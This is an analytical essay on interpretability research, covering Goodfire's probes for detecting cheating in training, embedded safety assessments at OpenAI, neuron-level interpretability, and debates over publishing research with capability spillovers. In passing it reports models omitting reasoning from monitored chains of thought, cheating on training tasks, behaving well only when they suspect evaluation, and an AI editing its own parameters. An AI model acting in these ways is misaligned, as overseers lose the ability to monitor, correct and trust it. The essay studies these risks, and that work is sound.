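The usual alternative to probes is to have another language model read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases this method misses and also work on data very different from their training examples. Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that a model can leave things out of its chain of thought when it detects that it may be monitored. Goodfire cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that newer models are better at controlling their written reasoning. If that trend continues, probes will become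 more valuable even without improving.

Probes also cost less than having a second model read the transcripts. Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, which is nearly a trillion tokens even at 2,000 tokens each. Goodfire considers using a second model prohibitively expensive at that scale. A probe can run while the activations are still in memory, so a developer could pause a training run as soon as the cheating starts, or repair a task that can't be solved honestly.

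Goodfire has also begun to use such signals as rewards in training, so far only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. As with the hallucination probes, a developer who trained on these signals would need another way to check that the cheating had stopped.

### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, two months after Goodfire published its monitors, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's agreement gave it the chance to apply its methods at OpenAI, which had considered buying the company that summer.

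Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using their own platform to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour. IT之家 reports that they will have access to internal signals from training and will look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can also see unfinished models, source code and training data, and speak to staff, as each assessment requires.

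The terms differ among the four organisations. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to provide independent findings to both the company and the public after six weeks on site. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

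For this reason, thezvi wrote that the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", while welcoming the extra help. Mother Jones called the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four, and objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Much of the wider criticism concerns Sam Altman's pledge in September that outside evaluators would get the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued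 that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Goodfire has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, a former prospective buyer of the company and a potential source of large contracts. Financial auditors have a similar problem because the companies they inspect pay them. Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire is another potential conflict because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

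A contractor with good tools can make OpenAI's models safer without being independent, by finding faults in training runs that OpenAI then fixes. But the public can't treat its findings as an outside check on OpenAI. It's also unclear how much Goodfire adds, because OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers. The best evidence would be faults that Goodfire found after OpenAI's staff had looked for them and missed them.

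### Are networks easier to read than they looked?

Goodfire has also funded basic research with investors' money. The most prominent result is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that interested Altman. Cammarata calls its argument a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early.

Cammarata's evidence starts with the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a pointed shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. His explanation is more convincing than a label fitted to the original pictures because it also covers other images.

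Cammarata makes a similar argument about InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Chris Olah found some of the early evidence for superposition. At the time, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. When he retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools.

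Cammarata argues that a neuron often acquires several meanings in sequence, each developing from the last. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the neuron's final state might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The much lower figure of 1.7% comes from his 2023 project at OpenAI, which studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When he recently returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This is a fairer comparison with the 1.7% because the model is the same.

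The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which you could call one topic or three. Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on such choices and says he included it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on neurons when they are strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

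The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied and gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a description, that model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because, if a neuron responds to Colorado, the model only has to notice that most random text isn't about Colorado. Asking it to tell text about Colorado from text about Utah would show whether the description is precise.

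In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

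For safety, the remaining gaps may matter more than the average. Nanda doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. An accurate description of each neuron wouldn't reveal the plan.

Cammarata argues that understanding builds up as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. He thinks it may be easier to explain a whole network than to search it for a vague concept such as deception. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. But explaining most of a network's neurons one by one falls far short of showing that no combination of them is dangerous.

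### Deployed, demonstrated or only claimed

The amount of evidence for the safety uses varies widely. In the table, "deployed" means a developer uses the method on its own models, and "demonstrated" means researchers have shown it working in experiments.

| Use | Main tool | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitors for weapons questions | Linear probe | Deployed | Small number of successful attacks to compare |
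| Google's monitors for cyberattacks | Probe over short windows of text | Deployed | Weak against attackers who adapt |
| Analysis in Anthropic's system cards | Steering and features | Deployed in testing | No answer key |
| Goodfire's monitors for cheating | Difference of averages | Demonstrated | Broad description of cheating |
| Goodfire's search for bad lessons in training data | Sparse autoencoder | Demonstrated | Fixes worked worst on unusual problems |
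| Readable neurons | Study of individual neurons | Demonstrated as science, claimed for safety | No guarantee of completeness |
| Goodfire's work inside OpenAI | Goodfire's platform | Claimed | Just begun, and not fully independent |

Both monitors that protect the public are based on simple probes. The two rows that depend most on exploring a model's internals without deciding beforehand what to look for are in the demonstrated group. The system cards fall between these two approaches, because Anthropic's researchers knew which concept to look for but needed an experiment on the model's internals to find out whether it mattered.

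Credit is as hard to trace here as it was with architecture. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in academic research in 2016, but safety researchers did much of the work of turning them into a reliable monitor. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the development of Anthropic's probes, had earlier co-written one of the papers that brought sparse autoencoders to language models. Sparse autoencoders later disappointed, but working on them may have helped prepare him to build probes that succeeded.

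Claude would still have had protection without probes, because Anthropic already had a two-classifier system with a similar record against attacks, at about eight times the cost. The clearest difference the probes made is therefore that roughly the same protection now costs much less. That could still reduce harm considerably if it leads developers to monitor conversations they would otherwise have left unchecked.

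## Do spillovers argue against doing or publishing the research?

AI safety researchers argued most about whether to do or publish interpretability research in 2023, soon after the designers of H3 borrowed a test from Anthropic's research on induction heads. Most of them wanted the research to continue, and disagreed mainly about who should see the results. Events since then support publishing nearly all of the research. There is still a case for keeping a few kinds of finding secret, including tests that stop working once developers train against them.

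### Soares's case for going private later

Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep a finding private if it could significantly advance the most capable models. He had long supported interpretability research and still did.

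His argument is mostly about timing. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and that making its research private would hold back growth it needed. But he expected that before researchers understood models well enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, they would stumble on serious capability improvements, and that they would have to start keeping their work private before that point. He hoped for a network of people across organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capability research private than interpretability research.

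Understanding a network better might improve both safety and capabilities. Someone who understood a game-playing network well enough to rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program could check the program for hidden flaws, and could probably also make it faster. One reply to Soares adds that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. If they do, the field may contribute more to capabilities than its modest record suggests.

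It is hard to know when to stop publishing, because the uses of a finding may become clear only years after it comes out, when nobody can take it back. Olsson and colleagues described a mechanism inside existing transformers, and researchers elsewhere used it to design a replacement for attention. A researcher who wanted to be safe would have to stop publishing long before finding anything dangerous, and accept the drawbacks of secrecy for years.

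Withholding interpretability research may slow the field more than people expect. A commenter called 1a3orn argued this in a reply to Soares, saying that people underestimate the harm because they imagine one big insight solving interpretability. If the field instead needs good tools, they will come from thousands of users who complain and make small fixes, as good cars and programming libraries did. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily look inside their models. This is a reasonable trade if people do look, and if what they see leads them to fix dangerous behaviour as well as poor performance.

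### Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case approach

In April 2023, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that the question has no general answer. They thought researchers should publish unless a finding helps capabilities more than safety. They reasoned that making AI safe is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, and that publication attracts newcomers, invites criticism and gives researchers something to show employers and funders.

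They saw three ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. A change meant to make a network easier to interpret could also make it more capable, a finding could inspire a new design, or interpretability tools could help engineers debug models faster. They knew of two findings that had inspired new designs, but of no interpretability change that had made a network more capable. Goodfire now sells an interpretability product for debugging models.

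The table applies their main considerations to induction heads.

| Consideration | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| How basic is the finding? | Very basic. It concerns how transformers use earlier text, so it could suggest new architectures. |
| How much does it help safety? | Indirectly. It showed that researchers could explain an important ability, but gave them no way to detect danger. |
| Who will read it? | Mostly people in machine learning with no particular interest in safety. |
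| What would happen otherwise? | Designers might have found a similar test, since the associative recall task is older than the research on induction heads. |
| Can the researchers change their minds? | No. |

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested widening the audience in stages, from a private document to a specialist forum, then a public preprint, then a conference. They considered basic insights the riskiest to publish, detection methods such as probes less risky, and more examples of a known kind of mechanism hardly risky. By these standards, Anthropic had some reason to show its induction head paper to a small group first.

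In hindsight, a delay would have achieved little. It might have held back efficient architectures by a few months, and it would have deprived other safety researchers of the field's best example of a mechanism that matters to a model's behaviour. One participant in the 2023 debate admired this line of Anthropic's research but thought that publishing it had been "pretty harmful", because it inspired work like Hyena. That judgement looks too harsh now, since leading chatbots have not used Hyena's design. But Hobbhahn and Chan warned against drawing comfort from cases like this. They expected a few findings to account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so several harmless publications are weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

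Hobbhahn and Chan also suspected that better tools would help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they helped safety. The evidence since then doesn't fit this well. Probes have the clearest safety benefit of any interpretability method, and a probe that only monitors a model leaves its abilities unchanged. Research on induction heads has influenced several model designs but has led to no comparable safeguard. Their ranking by type of finding has therefore been more accurate than their suspicion about proportionality. The ranking is imperfect too, because Goodfire has turned probes into training rewards, though this mostly improved the model's caution.

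### More people, easier work

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went much further than Soares and judged the whole field to be doing more harm than good. The commenter argued that interpretability findings can be used for either capabilities or safety, but that a neutral finding will mostly help capabilities because more people work on them and the work is easier. The commenter added that papers using interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered those using it for safety, and knew of only one new safety method to come out of interpretability, activation addition. Others in the discussion named a second, the steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues used to get truthful answers, which grew out of research on a network trained to play Othello.

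*Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* calls the conclusion "a super obvious point". It's less obvious when you take the two premises separately.

Suppose a field has *N* researchers. Each has a chance *u* of finding a use for a new result, and each makes *r* advances a year anyway. The result then leads to *N* × *u* extra advances, in a field that makes *N* × *r* a year, so it brings progress forward by

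(*N* × *u*) ÷ (*N* × *r*) = *u* ÷ *r* years

The number of researchers cancels out. If *u* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 1 in 10, then 1,000 capability researchers make one extra advance on top of their usual 100 a year, and 50 safety researchers make 0.05 of an advance on top of their usual five. Both fields gain a hundredth of a year, or a little under four days, even though the larger one publishes 20 times as many papers that use the result, which is the pattern the commenter noticed.

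This model is crude because it treats all advances as equal and assumes that no two researchers find the same use. Duplication would make the larger field gain even less. A finding could still favor capabilities if it is more useful to capabilities researchers, relative to what they would have achieved without it.

The second premise, that capability work is easier, doesn't establish this either. A commenter replied in the same discussion that a problem can be easy because it has many solutions. Adding another then helps little, whereas a single workable approach may greatly help people who are stuck.

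Suppose capability researchers have 20 independent approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 98.8%, and another approach raises it to 99.1%. Safety researchers have two approaches to theirs, each with a 5% chance of working. A third raises their chance of success from 9.8% to 14.3%. The added safety approach increases the chance of success by about 20 times as much as the added capabilities approach, even though it is only a quarter as likely to work.

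You can also choose numbers that favour the pessimist. Even according to the reply, safety may be so hard that most interpretability research doesn't help with it. If each safety approach had only a 0.1% chance of working, a third approach would add 0.1 percentage points, less than the capability researchers gained. Capability research also involves many separate improvements rather than a single problem to solve. More efficient attention and better training data both cut costs, and the savings multiply, so another improvement is worth having even after 20 others.

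The argument therefore doesn't hold against the whole field, but it has some force against findings about efficiency. These findings add to earlier savings and are rarely of much use to safety researchers. DuoAttention, which reduces the memory models need for long texts, is a good example, although its inventors weren't working on safety and wouldn't have considered keeping it private.

The commenter advised choosing narrower projects, such as studying the values a model has learned, and reporting only the parts that bear on safety. The person who replied thought this would work for problems researchers already know about, but that exploratory research is more likely to find the ones they don't. Goodfire's search of training data partly supports both views. It found flattery about nonsensical physics, which nobody was looking for, but Goodfire's fixes for that problem gave no reliable improvement.

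### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) is about why interpretability attracts so much money and talent. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. This surprised the post's author until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon and landing one on a Soviet city take very similar technology. The scientists were motivated by the story that they were part of a great scientific endeavour.

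The post suggests the same about interpretability's growing dominance of safety research. Partly understanding how models work could help AI companies find "unhobblings", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. Companies would then have a reason unrelated to safety to fund interpretability, and researchers could do the work with a clear conscience.

Commercial incentives can distort the field without anyone being dishonest. If companies hire for the kinds of safety research that also help them, young researchers will learn those kinds, and the others will seem to deserve their neglect. Amodei has openly told competitors that interpretability could bring a commercial advantage. Potts, writing in 2025 for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, urged the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety".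 His advice may well win over sceptical colleagues, as he intended, but following it would produce more capability spillovers.

The history of rockets supports the analogy less than it first appears to. The United States had missiles that could reach Soviet cities before it committed to a Moon landing. Its Atlas missile entered service as a weapon in 1959 and carried John Glenn into orbit in 1962. Much of the technology spilled over from weapons to space exploration, rather than the other way around. AI companies, too, were working on cheaper and more capable models without help from interpretability.

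You also can't infer from mixed motives whether the research prevents harm. Google has commercial reasons to keep criminals from using Gemini, but that doesn't make its probes worse at catching them. The analogy is more useful as advice to donors, who could look for valuable safety research that no company has a reason to fund.

### What openness has achieved

Neel Nanda, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, argued for openness. He wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, who build their careers on publications, and he accepted that some of them would be excited about capabilities. He thought the field had so far had little effect on capabilities or safety because it wasn't yet good at understanding models, and that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse it. He said beginners worried far too much, since an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce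 good research, let alone a capability advance.

Nanda did think it worth asking whether a result would directly help capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. But he saw this as a question about which projects to choose, because if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper of MIT took a similar view, and added that anyone who takes on risky research should have no financial stake in the outcome, a condition that researchers who hold shares in an AI company don't meet.

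Casper also disputed how much interpretability helps capabilities. In most examples he knew of, making a network easier to interpret made it perform worse. A developer would gain little from such a method except the ability to inspect the model, so publishing it would be low-risk.

Openness has since also helped the field find its mistakes, which is a further argument for it. Google DeepMind released its Gemma autoencoders publicly, and academics used them to show that prompting and simpler methods steer models better. DeepMind then published its own disappointing results with autoencoders. If each laboratory had kept its results private, several might have spent money and talent on the same idea for longer. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of the field's unsolved problems had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, including both Nanda and Casper.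 Secrecy would make it harder for people from competing organisations to agree publicly on what they don't know.

A closed network like the one Soares proposed could keep some of these benefits, because its members would still criticise each other. It would have more trouble including strangers, and the academics who tested steering might not have joined a group that asked them to restrict what they published.

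### Companies as gatekeepers

The people debating this in 2023 mostly pictured a researcher deciding whether to publish a result. Companies now do much of the leading work and decide what to release, and their commercial interests don't always match the public's interest in safety.

Soares wanted to keep certain findings away from people who would use them to build more capable models. An AI developer that withholds a finding may slow its spread to rivals, but the developer can still use it in its own models, so secrecy does little to slow that developer. Withholding the finding also keeps it from safety researchers elsewhere. Members of the network Soares proposed would promise not to use findings to build more capable models, but people employed to build the most capable models would find that promise hard to make.

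Goodfire's position differs somewhat because it sells its methods to several developers. But its researchers inside OpenAI plan to publish only some of what they learn, and the public won't be able to tell whether the rest would have helped other developers make their models safer.

Companies can also publish selectively to help safety. Anthropic and Google both described their monitoring probes in enough detail for other developers to copy the general design, without having to reveal how to train a better model. Amodei argues that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but that people can change "the order in which things are built". Publishing safeguards early and efficiency gains late would be one way to change that order. Companies already have some commercial reason to do this, since safeguards improve their reputation and efficiency gains are worth keeping from competitors.

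The most convincing reason for secrecy today is to keep developers from training against tests for deception, which has little to do with capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that developers may do this with any tests that researchers publish, and recommended holding some in reserve. Their warning matters more now that Goodfire and others use interpretability in training. However, hiding a test from the public doesn't stop a developer from training against it if its training team has the test. The test would have to stay with an outside assessor, preferably one that doesn't also sell training tools.

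*Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* describes a danger that secrecy would do even less to prevent. An AI system could learn something from experiments or users' feedback, then use interpretability to work out which of its parameters to change to make the lesson permanent. The idea is less far-fetched now that Goodfire sells AI agents that run experiments on models. But a system with access to its own parameters could already change them by ordinary fine-tuning. Interpretability would allow more precise edits, though the side effects of steering suggest that this precision is still hard to achieve. An AI system working inside a company might also be able to read the company's unpublished research, so limiting its access to parameters would protect people better than limiting publication.

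In 2023, Nanda was less concerned about publication rules than about what the field admires. He said he would be sad if pushing hard to make models better became the high-status thing to do. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related objection to the approach his team at Google DeepMind has since adopted. It argues that researchers have to commit, to some extent, either to understanding the model or to improving a score, and should be honest about which they are doing. The kind of score matters too, because a team that tries to reduce the number of cyberattacks its probe misses is much less likely to produce a better architecture than a team that tries to reduce a model's prediction error. Choices like these probably affect spillovers more than any publication policy, because they determine what researchers find.

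## How should spillovers count in judging returns?

Anthropic's paper on induction heads gave safety researchers a well-explained mechanism and gave the designers of H3 a test for alternatives to attention that need less compute. If a donor had funded the paper, their judgment of the grant would depend on whether they counted H3 as irrelevant, a harm or a benefit.

### Four ways to count

The simplest way to judge returns is to count only safety gains. A charity that exists only to prevent catastrophes might reasonably do this. This method assumes that spillovers are small or would have happened anyway. That assumption is roughly true of attention sinks, since several groups were close to the same fix. But the method treats two projects with equal safety gains as equally good, even if one also makes dangerous models cheaper to train.

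Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika would count capability gains against a project. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they compare two possible improvements on a model A. Model B is safer than A by some measure and equally capable, while model C is safer by that measure and more capable. B is clearly an improvement. C's extra intelligence could help it avoid accidents or do more damage, so its overall effect is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to show that they have improved the balance between safety and capability, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. People who think AI is advancing too fast would accept this standard more readily than a company that sells models.

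Some safety researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. The second reply slightly weakens their case, because a safety researcher does less harm by contributing to advances that others would make regardless.

A science agency or an investor would more naturally count commercial and scientific value as part of the return. Potts leans this way, arguing that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. Counting these benefits requires weighing them against a lower risk of catastrophe, which is hard for something like a better reading of heart scans.

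The last approach values a successful product only as evidence about the research. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that researchers show an insight is real when they use it to solve a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper recommended engineering applications partly as a sign of whether the field is making progress. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside the field. This approach suits researchers who care mainly about future safety and want to know which methods to trust.

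A success is stronger evidence that researchers have understood a mechanism correctly when it would have been unlikely without that understanding. Suppose you are 50% confident that they are right, and they build a working product based on what they think they know. If the product would work 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, its success raises your confidence only to 60%. If they instead solve a problem that has defeated everyone else, which they would manage 30% of the time if right and 3% if wrong, your confidence rises to 91%.

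By this standard, the probes that monitor Claude, however useful, are weak evidence that anyone understands Claude, because a probe can work without such understanding. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that standard machine learning is better suited than interpretability to problems that are easy to detect in a model's behaviour. A fairer test of interpretability is a problem that behaviour conceals, such as a model that acts well only because it suspects it is being evaluated.

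### A simple model

You can write these approaches as one formula:

net value = *s*S − *h*C + *b*B

S, C and B are the gains in safety, capability and other benefits that would not have happened without the research. The weights *s*, *h* and *b* set how much each gain counts. Someone who counts only safety sets *h* and *b* to zero. Subtracting capability gains requires a positive *h*, and adding commercial and scientific value requires a positive *b*. Treating success as evidence doesn't change the weights, but it changes your estimate of how much safety the research will eventually produce.

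The terms need a common unit, which could be time. Let S be the number of months by which a project advances safety research, and C the number by which it advances capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which a month of safety research at the usual share of a laboratory's computing power removes 8.3% of the danger in every later month. At that rate, eight months of research would halve the danger. The figure is a judgment about safety research in general, so it doesn't establish what a month of interpretability work achieves.

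With B set aside, a project does more good than harm when

*s*S > *h*C

or, dividing both sides by *s*C (assuming both are positive),

S/C > *h*/*s*

The ratio *h*/*s* is the number of months of safety research you would want in return for capability arriving a month sooner.

In an invented example, an architecture study advances safety research by 1 month and capability by 3 months. A monitoring project advances safety research by 0.8 months and does not advance capability. The table gives each project's net value in months of safety research.

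| *h*/*s* | Architecture study | Monitoring project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.8 |

The architecture study has an S/C of 1/3, so it becomes harmful once *h*/*s* exceeds 1/3. But a donor who can fund only one project should switch to monitoring once *h*/*s* exceeds about 0.07, because 1 − 3*h*/*s* then falls below 0.8. So even a donor who thinks faster capability progress is nearly harmless has reason to count it when choosing between similar projects.

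A project that improves safety at all and adds nothing to capabilities passes the test at any *h*. The monitors on Claude come close to adding nothing, but they may contribute a little indirectly. The newer ones use much less computing power than the first version did. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. Some of the computing power the monitors save could therefore go towards training more capable models.

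For induction heads, C is probably positive but small. Suppose that without Anthropic's paper, efficient alternatives to attention would have arrived three months later, and that these designs account for 5% of all progress in capability. C is then 0.15 months, or four to five days. At an exchange rate of 1, the paper breaks even if it advanced safety research by as much. It may well have, but nobody has measured this.

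### Measuring safety and capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety score and whether it also raises scores that track general ability. This works for a method that changes a model. Goodfire's work on false statements did fairly well on this test, because errors fell while scores on standard benchmarks hardly moved.

The test would have missed the spillover from induction heads, because that research produced no improved model to test. A donor who wants to estimate C for this kind of research has to follow what others do with it, which can take years.

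Measuring S is difficult because many safety scores mostly track general capability, including around half of those that *Safetywashing* examined. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with general capability in chat models. That is about the same as the 81.5% correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills. A donor who funds work to raise TruthfulQA scores may be paying for an improvement that the next model would have brought anyway.

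The choice of score can change the answer even for a single property, such as calibration. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. Another score measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation was 20.1%. Goodfire's system retracted more false claims than it corrected, so a measure like the second would better show whether the system made the model more honest about its uncertainty.

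More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Across three sets of attacks, the correlation between capability and resistance ranged from −28% to −43%. This supports counting the monitors on Claude and Gemini as a safety gain, since greater capability alone would probably not have provided the same protection. But the tests used models from 2024 and earlier, so the pattern may have changed.

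*Safetywashing* did not cover transparency research, which includes interpretability, because that field lacks well-established benchmarks. Donors therefore rely heavily on applicants' own accounts of how their work will help. According to the paper, researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A donor could ask every applicant to estimate C as well as S. Applicants would probably underestimate C, but the donor could later compare their estimates with what happened.

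### Is faster progress harmful?

The case for a positive *h* usually starts from differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for a strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare this strategy to climate policy, where developing low-emission technologies early can reduce the damage from climate change.

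The simplest form of the strategy sets *h* equal to *s*, so research helps if it brings safety forward by more months than it brings capability forward. The neutral finding in the earlier example advanced both fields by a little under four days, so it would be worth nothing. It would be worth publishing if *h* were any lower, and harmful if *h* were any higher.

Capability progress can make safety harder in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety work before new ones replace them. *Safetywashing* found that more capable chat models tended to contain more knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and to flatter users more.

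Faster progress also has an advantage, which Gan's model includes. In the model, some danger accumulates each month a powerful system is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn how to prevent harm, but it also spreads the same increases over more months, which lengthens exposure to the first kind of danger. A month's delay may therefore be worth less than a full month of safety research.

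People also disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people develop defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He recommends that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds regularly reassess such judgments.

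Bostrom himself has since made a case in which *h* could be negative. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years with it if it keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

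(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay that makes the launch safer, waiting often becomes the better choice, though usually for less than ten years. So even on his assumptions, *h* can be positive while safety research is reducing the risk quickly enough to justify the wait.

This conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct early. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends this perspective as worth studying but doesn't claim it is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring speed, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

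Matt Clancy, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined a similar disagreement about biology in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it may also help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If no disaster could end civilisation, the benefits would outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers raised annual mortality by less than about 0.15%. The best forecasts he could find were well below that.

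If the chance of extinction is included, the answer depends on whose forecast you use. Clancy's forecasts come from a tournament where subject experts and people with strong forecasting records debated the risks. Even after the debate, the experts' estimates implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the other group's. With the experts' figures, one version of his model implies that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the other group's figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for this to be true. Clancy leans towards the lower estimates and deliberately leaves out risks from AI.

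If disagreements about *h* in AI are anywhere near as large, better measurements of S and C will settle only the extreme cases. A study with an S/C of 2 passes if *h*/*s* is 1 but fails badly if *h*/*s* is 10. Donors who disagree about *h* can still agree on projects with almost no effect on capability.

Capability spillovers also matter for rules about how much laboratories must devote to safety. In most of the cases Gan tested, a regulator that fixed each activity's share of computing power in advance did almost as well as one that first learned how productive safety research was. Waiting had a larger advantage when safety research also advanced capability. In that case, the rule also affects how soon powerful models arrive and how much customers gain or lose, so the regulator has more reason to learn about spillovers before committing.

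### The economic case for counting benefits

Economists generally regard research spillovers as good. When a company does research, other companies can learn from it, but they can also lose customers to the improved product. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects in data on American companies. A company's research spending may rise because its industry is already doing well, so they used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research. The learning effect was larger, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company.

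In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and estimated that the return to society from additional research had risen from three to four times the company's own return.

These results support a positive *b*. But the knowledge that passed from Anthropic to the designers of H3 is the kind of spillover that economists typically count as a benefit and that Hendrycks and Mazeika would count as a possible harm. The economic estimates can't resolve this disagreement, because they are based on how companies performed and don't account for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

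The multiples are also averages across many companies. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies generate lower returns to society because they tend to work in technological niches. That could apply to a start-up such as Goodfire, although other companies can learn from the research it publishes.

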